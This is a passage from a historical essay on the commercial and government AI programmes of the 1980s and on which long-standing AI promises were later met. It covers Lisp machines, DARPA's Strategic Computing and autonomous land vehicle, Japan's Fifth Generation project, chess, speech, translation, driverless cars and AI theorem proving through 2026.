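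Special hardware gave Lisp machines a fixed advantage over ordinary processors of the same age, but ordinary processors were improving quickly. Sun and Apollo also had far more customers for their general-purpose workstations. By one rough estimate, 7,000 Lisp machines had been sold by 1988. Designing a new processor costs about the same however many machines a company sells. If a design costs $20 million, for example, a firm that sells 1,000 machines must recover $20,000 on each, while a firm that sells 50,000 needs only $400. The Lisp machine makers therefore could not afford to update their designs as often, and cheaper computers were soon running Lisp programs faster.

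Expert systems were meanwhile moving away from Lisp. In 1980, XCON took about 15 minutes of computing per order on a VAX. DEC rewrote the inference engine in Bliss, a language much closer to the hardware, and tests suggested this would cut the time to about a minute and a half. In 1986 Bobrow and colleagues thought the "high-performance, low-cost, personal Lisp machines" then on sale might have made the rewriting unnecessary. The market for those machines collapsed the following year. Hewlett-Packard sold the AI Workstation, which Cagan described as "a software system".

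Symbolics and Texas Instruments tried to adapt by putting their processors on circuit boards for other companies' computers, including the Macintosh. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt before it could release its next model, and most Lisp machine makers had left the business by the early 1990s.

The Lisp machine market could have collapsed without anyone breaking a promise about AI. Even if expert systems had done everything Feigenbaum hoped, companies would still have preferred to run them on cheaper, faster computers. The dates support this reading, since buyers deserted Lisp machines in 1987, but DuPont still had 500 expert systems in development a year later. The makers did misjudge how long customers would pay extra for special hardware, but that was a forecast about the computer market rather than AI.

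The collapse still damaged AI's reputation. Symbolics was one of the most visible companies that investors associated with the field, and its shareholders lost money whether or not the programs on its machines worked.

### Rival accounts of the collapse

Muehlhauser thinks this boom promised narrow products, not human-level AI, partly because he found only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. A 1982 article in Fortune did open by asking whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but he reads this as a hook, because the rest of the article dwelt on how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. He admits that his sample of forecasts is not very diverse, though it would be surprising if a widespread belief in imminent human-level AI had produced so few forecasts.

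Senator blames careless promises about the expert systems themselves, and adds that companies often started with the technology and then looked for a problem to solve with it. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, likewise describes a boom with "unrealistic expectations", much like the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. XCON gives this view some support. McDermott credits its survival partly to colleagues at DEC who worked hard to stop people expecting too much, but unrealistic hopes still nearly ended it.

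But more modest claims would not have made the rules cheaper to maintain. They would have led fewer companies to start, making both the boom and the bust smaller. Not everyone was careless, either. Bobrow and colleagues warned in a widely read computing journal in 1986 that expert systems were "no panacea". Polit, who worked at DEC, the company that had gained most from expert systems, gave similar advice.

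Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, places the causes in the 1970s. According to *NLP Meets the World*, he argues that American funding cuts in that decade took five to ten years to have their full effect because projects already approved ran their course. If the cuts came around 1975, the damage should have appeared between 1980 and 1985, when money for AI was growing fast. The delay better explains a shortage of specialists than a shortage of money. Fewer students trained in the late 1970s would mean fewer specialists in the 1980s, and Polit reports that groups within DEC competed for the few who were available. But cuts could also push researchers into industry. Peter Hart moved into expert systems when ARPA's money for the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute ran out, and he later co-founded a company to sell them.

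Hendler's second cause is that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems once they succeeded, and turned to problems on which they had made less progress. There is evidence of this from before the bust, when Minsky and Roger Schank told Fortune in 1984 that the current systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They may well have been right, but a field will find it hard to defend itself with its one commercial success if its leaders say the techniques are old. This cause would have hurt research grants more than the market, since businesses choosing software do not much care what AI researchers think of it. Hendler's third cause, the spread of cheap hardware, fits the fate of the Lisp machine makers.

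Haigh's account explains the commercial failure of expert systems best, because he compares them with a technology that succeeded. Relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables, began at about the same time and in much the same way. People disputed whether they were practical, laboratories built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with university connections sold the software as a general tool. Both inventions earned Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. Yet the database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Both technologies were immature and raised high hopes, so those factors alone cannot explain the difference. Haigh attributes it to the buyers' lack of skilled staff.

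That is probably only part of the answer, because databases need specialist staff too, and companies hired them. But a company can load a database with records it already has and use it in every department, whereas a shell becomes useful only after someone has extracted knowledge that nobody has written down, and the result serves one task. The comparison also covers only two technologies, and Haigh notes that the decline may have been partly an American and British phenomenon. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

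According to Senator, Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, which competed with expert systems. Their customers could then apply a few simple rules to data they were already paying to maintain.

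## Two ten-year government plans: Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

While companies were buying expert systems, two governments were funding abilities that no machine yet had. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982, and DARPA started Strategic Computing a year later. The planners of both programmes looked about ten years ahead and set dates for these abilities. The evidence that missed deadlines cost AI its support is surprisingly thin even here, where it should be strongest. DARPA's best-known project, a self-driving vehicle, passed its last major test the day before the review that ended its schedule.

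### How DARPA set its dates

Strategic Computing began as a compromise between two officials. Robert Kahn, by then head of DARPA's computing office, wanted to pay for chips, parallel computers and AI software, and to follow the research wherever it led. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress, the White House and the armed forces would pay only for products they could use. Lynn Conway, whom DARPA hired to run the programme, put both views into the plan that DARPA issued in October 1983. Roland concludes that nobody reconciled the two views.

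The planners drew the programme as a pyramid. New chips at the bottom would allow fast parallel computers, which carry out many operations at once. Those computers would run programs for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning, and three military applications at the top would use the programs. The applications would also "pull" development of the lower layers, because a vehicle that had to see by a given year would need a fast enough computer before then.

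Each application had to offer the forces a substantial benefit and require advances in the technology that seemed achievable, and the planners wanted all three services to have a stake in the program. The army got the vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. Kahn had first proposed an underwater vehicle, which would have had no obstacles to avoid, but the navy was already doing secret research on underwater navigation. Clinton Kelly, who ran the applications, wanted a walking machine until colleagues persuaded him that wheels would be simpler.

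The plan set targets by fiscal year for each ability:

| Ability | First target | Middle targets | Last target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1986: recognise crude objects in simple terrain | 1988: match landmarks to a map; 1990: do so in complex terrain, with obstacles | 1992: reconnaissance in changing surroundings |
| Speech in a cockpit | 1986: 100 words from one known speaker | None | 1989: 200 words from any speaker |
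| Speech in moderate or low noise | 1988: 1,000 words, after adapting to the speaker | None | 1992: 10,000 words from any speaker, with natural grammar |
| Written language | 1986: commands and database queries | 1988: paragraphs of intelligence about air threats; 1990: conversation about a plan | 1993: understanding streams of text for several users |

Many of these figures came from what the applications would need. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the planners chose the sizes of the speech vocabularies with the three applications in mind. A date derived from a commander's needs is a requirement, and it is also a forecast only if people who know the methods think they can meet it.

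Kelly and a colleague asked experienced vision researchers what a reasonable schedule would be. Kelly found their answers too cautious and, as he later put it, "sort of added twenty percent" to their figures. The researchers protested and he gave some ground, but they still thought the final schedule was too hard, while he thought it was too easy. This is the clearest case in this history of a sponsor's official, rather than a researcher, making a timetable more optimistic.

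### What faster computers were supposed to do

The planners estimated how much computing they needed by scaling up from laboratory experiments. One university had built a small robot that found its way down a corridor, stopping after each metre to analyse the scene again, which took 15 minutes of computing. DARPA wanted its vehicle to reach 60 kilometres an hour, at which speed it would cover a metre in 0.06 seconds. To run the corridor robot's program at that speed, a computer would have to be faster by a factor of

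$$\frac{900 \text{ seconds}}{0.06 \text{ seconds}} = 15{,}000.$$

That factor covers speed alone. A corridor has a flat floor and straight walls, and the vehicle would eventually have to cross open country.

The planners estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. Elsewhere in the plan, discussing vision research, they estimated that the vehicle project's long-range objectives would require a trillion operations a second. The vehicle's navigation program would need about 6,500 rules and would have to run at 7,000 rules a second, while existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second. All the computing equipment had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

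Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the programme assumed existing approaches to vision, language and expert systems were ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved. That is mostly right, but the planners were more careful than this suggests. They admitted that programs could recognise objects only in very specific settings and that vision would need "significant advances" in how programs modelled the world. They also chose applications partly to test whether laboratory methods would behave differently at full size. But they still set a date for the advances, treating new ideas as if they were as predictable as new chips.

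The targets also depended on one another. Suppose the vehicle needed a new vision program, a new planning program and a new computer, and each had a 70% chance of arriving on time. If the chances were independent, the chance of all three arriving on time would be only about 34% ($0.7^3$). DARPA made this worse by hiring the company that would build the vehicle before hiring many of the researchers who were supposed to supply its vision. Two of the research groups got their contracts in August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first public run.

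### The autonomous land vehicle

According to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the vehicle had to drive on and off roads, in changing light and shadow, with all its computers on board. In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won a $10.6 million contract to build it. It built an eight-wheeled box about ten feet high, with its sensors in a single large eye at the front.

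For the first demonstration the vehicle followed a road in four steps:

1. A colour video camera photographed the road ahead, and a special computer sharpened the contrast between the road and its surroundings.
2. A program traced the two edges of the road and calculated a line of points down the middle.
3. A second program compared these points with earlier ones. If they looked plausible, it planned a path along them, and if not, it made up a path from stored data.
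4. A third program compared the vehicle's actual course with the planned path and corrected the steering.

DARPA had added this demonstration to the original schedule, six months ahead of what should have been the first one. Roland gives the requirements and results of the main tests:

| Date | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a kilometre of fairly straight paved road, using vision at least 75% of the time | 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, 870 metres of it by vision |
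| November 1985 | 10 km/h on the straight and 3 km/h round a sharp curve, stop at a junction, turn round and come back | Passed, though the vehicle often behaved erratically |
| November 1987 | Average 10 km/h, reach 20 km/h and avoid obstacles | Averaged 14 km/h, reached 20 km/h, and steered round plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h |

The first run was at slow walking pace. Another demonstration in June 1986 went so well that Kelly repeated it for the press. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle also drove cross-country, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks on a route it chose itself using a digital map and its sensors. Roland calls this a first for an autonomous vehicle.

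The methods behind these results were narrow, even though the project appeared to be on schedule. The vehicle could tell tarmac from the dirt beside it until heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the road. Low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the surface also confused it, as did tree shadows and patches of new asphalt. The team tried four programs for finding the road. The first sometimes concluded that the road had folded back under itself. The second assumed flat ground and failed on hills, and the third handled hills but failed on curves. The fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. A faster computer would have made the fourth program usable but would not have solved the problems with glare and dirt.

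The pressure to give demonstrations made the narrowness worse. Martin Marietta could not risk a public failure, so it ran over 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration and bought most of the original components off the shelf. Outside researchers were supposed to try their programs on the vehicle, but it was rarely available, and their software did not run on the company's computers.

On 6 November 1987, the day after the last demonstration, a panel of officials and researchers visited the site. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised the company's efforts but criticised the project as "too much demo-driven", saying that much of the work went into looking for existing techniques that could be put together for a show. DARPA then dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, few of whom wanted it. It cancelled the project the following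 April, days after Kelly left the agency. Accounts that date the project's end to late 1987 are describing the earlier decision to drop the milestones.

DARPA had spent over $13 million on the first phase and expected to pay another $3 to 4 million a year for the test bed alone. The army, the intended customer, had no plans for robot combat vehicles and had taken little interest. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, and so an easy target. He had misunderstood the purpose of a research vehicle, but his remark shows how little the army had been involved.

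The navy's project went better because the navy helped to run it. DARPA set up a test room beside the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and fed it the same data as the real one. By 1987 the navy was routinely using an expert system there that did readiness work in 90 minutes that usually took the staff 15 hours. The project was much less ambitious than a self-driving vehicle, and its users had defined what the system should do.

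### Why speech recognition met its target

Vision and speech recognition research had the same sponsor, began at about the same time, and got faster machines during the programme. By January 1986 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker, and in 1987 it recognised 1,000 words with 95% accuracy. By the end of the programme, systems could recognise 10,000 words of natural speech from any speaker in moderate noise, which was the plan's final target. Roland judges that the results exceeded it.

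The work depended on two statistical methods. DARPA's researchers divided spoken English into 48 sounds plus silence, and used hidden Markov models to estimate, from recordings, how likely each sound was to produce a given signal. They also counted which words tend to follow one another. After "turn", for example, "right" is far more common than "write", so a program can choose between two words that sound the same without understanding either. Both methods improve with more recordings and more computing, and the planners had imagined that progress on all the other problems would come the same way.

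Vision researchers had no such method. David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) had raised hopes by explaining how a machine might work out the shape of a scene from edges, shading and texture. Roland concludes that vision benefited least of the programme's AI fields from the increase in computing power, because the machines could process the images but had no algorithms to interpret them with human speed and accuracy. By 1987 a revised plan no longer promised reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993. Budget cuts somewhat weaken the comparison, because they kept some of the expected parallel machines from the vehicle and battle management projects, but the vehicle did receive one of the new machines that year.

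Expert systems fell short in a similar way. The plan called for a general-purpose tool that could handle 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 of them a second. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at one of the two companies with contracts to build such a tool, gave the goal as 10,000 rules or more. His revised article for the 1992 edition made no prediction about speed. Neither company produced the general tool, and the military projects used programs written for each task.

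### Budget cuts, new leaders and a new goal

The programme never had the money in its plan, as Roland's figures show:

| Fiscal year | Planned ($ million) | Available or spent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

Over the four years this comes to about a quarter less than planned. Much of the 1985 gap arose because DARPA handed its research on gallium arsenide chips to the new missile defence programme. The 1986 cuts were more serious. Congress had already reduced military research when, in December 1985, President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic cuts to balance the federal budget. He exempted military personnel and missile defence, so everything else in the defence budget lost more. DARPA's two computing offices, which merged that year, lost 31% of their combined budget between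 January and July.

These cuts had nothing to do with disappointment in AI, and they reduced funding for parallel computers more than for AI. The budget for parallel computers fell from nearly $40 million to under $25 million, while the AI budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and recovered the next year. The tighter budget made it harder to keep every promise, but it does not explain why DARPA then turned away from AI in particular.

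A change of leaders explains more. By the end of 1985 Cooper, Kahn and Conway had all left. In the autumn of 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the computing office. He preferred to wait for a technology that was already advancing fast enough for DARPA's fairly small budget to go a long way, rather than set a distant goal and struggle towards it. He thought parallel computing was such a technology and AI was not.

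Schwartz gave unusually explicit reasons for a sponsor. He thought AI was possible in principle but complained that computers were still too slow for it, which sounds like an argument about timing. He also thought that the current methods did not scale and that money could not produce the missing ideas. He compared the work to rowing to the moon, where adding rowers does not help. "If you don't have the idea," he said, "you can't create it by a crash program." The man cutting the budget was thus giving the capability explanation, though he reached it partly from general conviction. When Carnegie Mellon's researchers showed him figures for three years of progress in speech, language and navigation, he told them he saw no improvement and no new ideas.

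Under Schwartz, the office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and he ended the vehicle project. But he cut selectively, raising the budgets for speech and for Carnegie Mellon's own self-driving van and starting small programmes in neural networks and machine learning. Robert Simpson, one of his programme managers, argued that the price of a single bomber could fund AI research for a decade. Schwartz was unmoved, but Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who had recruited him, later restored much of the basic AI funding for 1991.

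DARPA moved the money towards machines for scientific calculation. Stephen Squires, who ran the parallel computing work, had found that machines meant for AI programs were also good at arithmetic, and he began aiming for a trillion calculations a second. A second plan, drafted in 1989 but never released, removed machine intelligence's separate place in the pyramid and made it part of "software". By the end of the programme in 1993, DARPA had spent just over $1 billion, and a federal initiative in high-performance computing had adopted the pyramid as its emblem.

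### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 a Japanese committee presented plans for a new kind of computer, the "Fifth Generation", at an international conference in Tokyo. The name came from the usual count of computer generations, from vacuum tubes through transistors to successive types of chip. In April 1982 the ministry opened a research institute, ICOT, under Kazuhiro Fuchi, who staffed it with young researchers on loan from Japan's electronics companies and national laboratories.

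The committee wanted computers that ordinary people could talk to, that could draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge, and that could translate between languages. Roland thinks the hope of machine translation was a large part of the motive. One target was a translation system with 100,000 words that would do 90% of the work and leave the rest to people. Bar-Hillel had warned in 1960 that the last part of translation takes far more effort than the first.

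ICOT based its work on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer answers questions by proving the answers from them. Given the rule "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z" and a list of parents and their children, the computer can find anyone's grandchildren without further instructions. Each use of a rule counts as one logical inference. Machines of the early 1980s performed tens of thousands of inferences a second, and the project aimed for 100 million to a billion by using many processors at once.

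The project cost the ministry more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million, less than half of what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing. ICOT and its partner companies first built a workstation for logic programs, then linked up to 64 of its processors. By 1992 they had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors. These machines passed 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range. At a final conference in June 1992, researchers showed programs that reasoned about legal cases, compared protein sequences and proved theorems. The project ran about a year past its ten-year term, a short overrun for research of this size.

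But hardly anyone outside the project wanted the machines. Like the Lisp machine makers, ICOT had designed special hardware for one style of programming while ordinary processors were improving every year. Logic programming had been attractive because the computer would search for an answer by itself, trying one rule and then backing up to try another. To keep hundreds of processors from interfering with one another, ICOT adopted a version in which the computer commits to one rule and does not go back, so programmers had to write any search themselves. Talking to computers in ordinary language, the aim that had caught the world's attention, had become a minor part of the work. ICOT met a speed target but did not deliver the abilities that the speed was supposed to provide.

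Afterwards, the Japanese government gave up logic programming machines but kept funding intelligent computing. The ministry paid for two more years in which researchers adapted ICOT's software to ordinary computers and gave it away. In 1992 it started another ten-year programme of similar scale, Real World Computing, which put more weight on neural networks and pattern recognition. It is less clear what happened to companies' own AI spending, because Japan's economy slowed sharply at the same time.

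### Japan's plan as an American argument

The Fifth Generation had most of its effect in the United States before ICOT had built anything. In 1983, Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck wrote a book about the project. Feigenbaum, who had a commercial stake in expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake America in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested massively in expert systems. He asked for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Haigh describes his campaign as hugely successful.

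The argument let American researchers ask for money without making a risky forecast of their own. They could point to what Japan said it would have by the early 1990s and ask whether the United States could do without it. The campaign led the US government to expect what Japan only hoped to achieve, though the Japanese list of goals was no better evidence that they were reachable than a similar list written at Stanford would have been.

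The book was not the only cause of Strategic Computing. Roland lists four causes, including Kahn's belief that the separate technologies were ready to combine, Reagan's willingness to spend on defence and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. Japan, however, alarmed many in Congress more than the Soviet Union did. Roland also finds that the American lead in AI and software grew during the decade, which would have weakened the argument from Japanese competition.

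### Would a longer schedule have helped?

Comparing Martin Marietta's vehicle with Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's van, comes close to an experiment. Navlab started in 1986 under the same sponsor and worked on the same problem, but its builders had no public demonstrations to prepare. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. By 1991 the researchers had concluded that no single vision system could handle every kind of road. With later funding they built a second vehicle that drove itself at up to 62 miles an hour on a highway, using neural networks, a technique that Strategic Computing's planners had discounted. More time did help, but these researchers were free to change their methods. With five more years and the same series of demonstrations, Martin Marietta might well have just written a fifth and a sixth road-finding program.

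A longer schedule might also have saved the vehicle project. If DARPA had let the vision research run for three or four years before hiring a company to build the vehicle, the company would have had better programs to install, and DARPA would not have paid for a vehicle that few researchers could use. The project would still have needed support from the army and the office director.

More time would have helped the general expert system tool less. Its builders got faster computers but still could not combine all the planned features in one program. Schwartz may have been too quick to judge other fields, but Hayes-Roth came to agree with him on this point, writing in 1993 that the current generation of such systems "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

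Japan tried the longer schedule on a small scale by adding two years after 1992. Few companies adopted ICOT's programs, even though by then they were free and ran on the cheap workstations that customers already owned, which removed the objection to special hardware.

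## Whether more time would have been enough

Japan gave ICOT's programs two extra years, which was too little to show whether a method only needed more time. Most of the older promises are now thirty to seventy years old. Machines have since beaten the world chess champion, taken dictation, translated documents, driven on public streets and proved famous theorems, so the people who promised these things were right that a computer could do them.

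Later success is not enough to confirm the timeline explanation. When computers gain a promised ability late, a promise about computers in general was wrong only about the date, but a promise about a particular method was also wrong about the method if it had to be replaced. Simon's ten-year predictions named no method, so they can fairly be read as promises about computers in general. The claim about the method matters more for judging a funding cut, because it bears on whether continued funding would have produced the ability.

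| Ability | Promised for | Reached | Method that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | Search on special hardware |
| Recognising continuous speech, 10,000 words from any speaker | 1992 | By 1993 in laboratories; 1997 in a dictation product | Statistics learned from recordings |
| Useful translation without an editor | 1957–59 | 1970s for rough reading; 2000s and 2010s for general use | Hand-written rules, then learning from translated texts |
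| Driving with nobody at the wheel | 1992 for a military vehicle; 2020 for private cars | 2020, in part of one American city | Trained networks, laser scanners and detailed maps |
| Proving an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 or 2026, depending on what counts as important | Symbolic search in 1996, a trained language model in 2026 |

### Chess

In the late 1950s Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote a chess program. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes it as the first to try to imitate how grandmasters play. It took more than an hour to make each move.

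Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied much more on speed. Its 480 chess chips examined an average of 200 million positions a second. Campbell and colleagues (2002), in *Deep Blue*, credit the win to those chips, running them in parallel, searching some lines more deeply, a complex formula for judging positions, and a database of grandmaster games.

Combinatorial explosion was as bad as Lighthill had said, but it mattered less in chess than he expected. With 35 legal moves at each turn and 80 turns in a game, there are about $10^{123}$ possible games. A standard shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. At its best it reduces the number to

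$$35^{80/2} = 35^{40} \approx 10^{62},$$

which is still far too many for any computer. Deep Blue did not have to reach the end of the game, however. It only had to see far enough ahead to beat Kasparov. With pruning at its best, each further turn multiplies the work by $\sqrt{35}$, or about 6. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, enough to look 13 or 14 turns ahead. A computer a thousand times slower would see about four turns less, and in chess four turns are worth a great deal.

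Chess is therefore the best case for the timeline explanation. Progress came from the same kind of search on faster machines. In 1988 Deep Thought, built at Simon's university, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. It searched up to 700,000 positions a second. Several of its builders then moved to IBM and made a machine about 300 times as fast. By then forecasting had become easier. *ComputerChess History*, written before Kasparov's defeat, predicted that fast hardware and sophisticated software would beat him within a few years.

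Crocker (1997), in *Re*, a message to an internet discussion list, argued that the 1997 match did not count because Deep Blue's builders had tuned it to beat Kasparov. He thought it would have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship, and he expected to wait another few years for a computer champion. Ten years later, programs of similar strength ran on ordinary personal computers, so his objection no longer had much force. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, had already calculated that a redesigned chip could search 30 million positions a second, against 2 to 2.5 million for the originals, and might let a desktop computer beat the champion.

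Simon's idea of copying grandmasters is the only one that gets little support from this history. Search was part of symbolic AI from the start, and forty years of better hardware made it good enough for chess.

### Speech and translation

DARPA's speech researchers reached the 10,000-word target of the 1983 plan by the end of the programme in 1993. In 1997 Dragon Systems began to sell a program that took continuous dictation on a personal computer. The company's co-founder James Baker had written Harpy's predecessor, also called Dragon, and later systems brought back the probabilities that Harpy lacked. More time was therefore enough for the probabilistic method of the 1970s, but not for Harpy's fixed list of sentences, which had met that decade's official target.

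Rule-based translation did get decades more time. Systran, which grew out of the Georgetown work, went into service with the US Air Force in 1970 and with the European Commission in 1976. It gave readers the gist of a document, and people edited the output when readers needed more. If that counts as useful, Dostert's promise was fulfilled in the 1970s, about fifteen years late. But rule-based systems never translated arbitrary text well, and Bar-Hillel had explained in 1960 why they would not.

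Learning from data did much better. In 2006 Google opened a free translation service that used statistics from large collections of translated text, and ten years later it began replacing this method with neural networks. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists speech recognition and translation among the advances that such networks made possible. Nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need, because training on enormous amounts of text supplied much of the same knowledge, including which kinds of pen can hold a box. In 2026 Google was advertising live speech translation from more than 70 languages in a sponsor's notice accompanying a podcast interview (Patel, *Grant Sanderson*). The advertisement doesn't show how well the product works, but nobody could have sold one like it in 1966 or 1996.

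For translation, then, the capability explanation is right about the rule-based method but not about computers in general. The American agencies that withdrew in 1966 gave up rules that would have taken decades to become modestly useful, but also the language research proposed by the ALPAC committee, which might have led to the statistical methods sooner.

### Driverless vehicles

Martin Marietta's hand-written road-finding programs did not lead to automated driving, which required methods that learn. But forecasters kept predicting when it would arrive, and Mitchell collects several examples from the 2010s. The *Guardian* predicted in a 2015 headline that its readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020, and in 2016 *Business Insider* predicted ten million self-driving cars by the same year. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expected over a million cars to have full self-driving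 software a year later. Mitchell found in 2021 that none of these forecasts had come true.

A smaller version of the promise did come true on time. In 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Its cars recognise their surroundings using trained networks, along with laser scanners and maps the company prepares in advance. Coverage has spread city by city. In September 2026, Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* remarked in passing that people's experience of driverless cars still depended on whether they lived in the Bay Area or Boston. The promise that cars would drive themselves didn't specify where, and most of the difficulty turned out to be in making them work in more places.

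Investors lost patience with some driverless-car companies after the missed dates of 2020, but AI as a whole kept growing. This also suggests that missed dates alone don't cause an AI winter.

### Theorems

In 1996 EQP, a symbolic program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. EQP searched for proofs by rewriting equations. If that theorem was important enough, Simon's approach achieved what he had promised, 29 years late. Most mathematicians would probably have wanted a more important theorem, and programs of this kind did not solve the best-known open problems even with three more decades of faster computers.

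Trained language models solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026. In May, OpenAI's model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* judged that the result would merit publication in a top journal even if people had produced it without AI. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

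On 6 October it released 372 groups of results at once. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas, calls that day "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history" in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly improving on the standard approximation is NP-hard. She found the paper on it almost unreadable without AI help, and its central construction completely new. Another result answers a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected. That matters for Simon's forecast that a computer would "discover" a theorem as well as prove it.

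The method draws little on the Logic Theorist's. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a single model did the work, mostly from one standard prompt. OpenAI tried it on about 4,000 problems. Most attempts failed, but each solution it found took an average of only three hours of computing.

Symbolic methods still had a part. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had pursued since 1859. He published about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the "fuzzy and statistical" model with Lean's checker, "an older style of computation" that follows rules literally. The founders of AI had expected programs like the checker to find proofs as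 well.

By this stricter standard, Simon's prediction took sixty-nine years to come true instead of ten. But forecasters were now expecting results too late rather than too early. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

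### What happened to promises elsewhere in computing

Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that people made overoptimistic predictions for computer graphics, databases, scientific computing and communication through computers, as well as for AI. Those other fields eventually surpassed the predictions, whereas the AI community's approaches "conspicuously failed to deliver on Simon's central promises". AI and these other fields had the same decades and the same improvements in hardware, so lack of time cannot fully explain why AI fell short.

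Haigh attributes much of this to the mathematics of the problems. In the 1970s, AI researchers applied the new theory of computational complexity and found that the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning were NP-complete or harder. The work of drawing a picture grows roughly in proportion to its detail. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore draw about a thousand times as much detail, but it can extend a blind search by only a few steps.

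However, he gives no specific forecasts for graphics or databases, so it is hard to tell how late they were, and he chose fields that succeeded. Simon's promises also included chess, where search did succeed. The comparison is still good evidence that hype alone doesn't ruin a field, because the other fields had plenty of it.

### Mitchell's fallacies

Mitchell argues that experts kept misjudging how far they had to go mainly because they took success at one task as a first step towards general intelligence. Bar-Hillel had called this the "first-step fallacy", and Dreyfus took up the term. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

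The fallacy turns a mistake about ability into a mistake about time, as it probably did for Simon in 1957. If a program for checkers is not on the road to ordinary conversation, nobody can work out a date of arrival from the distance covered so far. Mitchell identifies three other errors that make the road look shorter:

- People assume that what is easy for them is easy for machines. Proving a theorem takes conscious effort, so it looks hard, while seeing a road feels effortless because people are unaware of the work their brains do.
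- Researchers give programs flattering names. Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that someone who calls part of a program UNDERSTAND may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested calling it G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it understood anything.
- Researchers assume that intelligence can do without a body, so that reasoning alone would be enough.

Even the doubters were optimistic. In 1961, Claude Shannon warned that translation might need a new type of computer. Mitchell quotes him that same year confidently expecting something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years.

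Her argument fits systems that sponsors paid for before the winters, such as Harpy and XCON, as well as the later Deep Blue. Each did one job, and getting better at that job brought it no closer to doing any other. Her argument also helps explain why machines won at chess long before they could drive through a city.

It fits the systems of 2026 less well, because one general model produced OpenAI's results in many branches of mathematics. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who advised OpenAI on the October release, told Mint that a model capable of solving a Millennium problem would probably be "capable of doing lots of other things" (*AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*). Patel once wondered whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a person can. Grant Sanderson, who makes films about mathematics, told him it would be just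 another benchmark, and Patel now thinks Sanderson was right. According to Understanding AI, it remains possible that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Sceptics can make the opposite error. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving Millennium problems as the time to panic. He complains that people now dismiss each such result and name another test. Sceptics who do this can never be proved wrong, much like a forecaster who never gives a date.

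### Mathematical limits on the old methods
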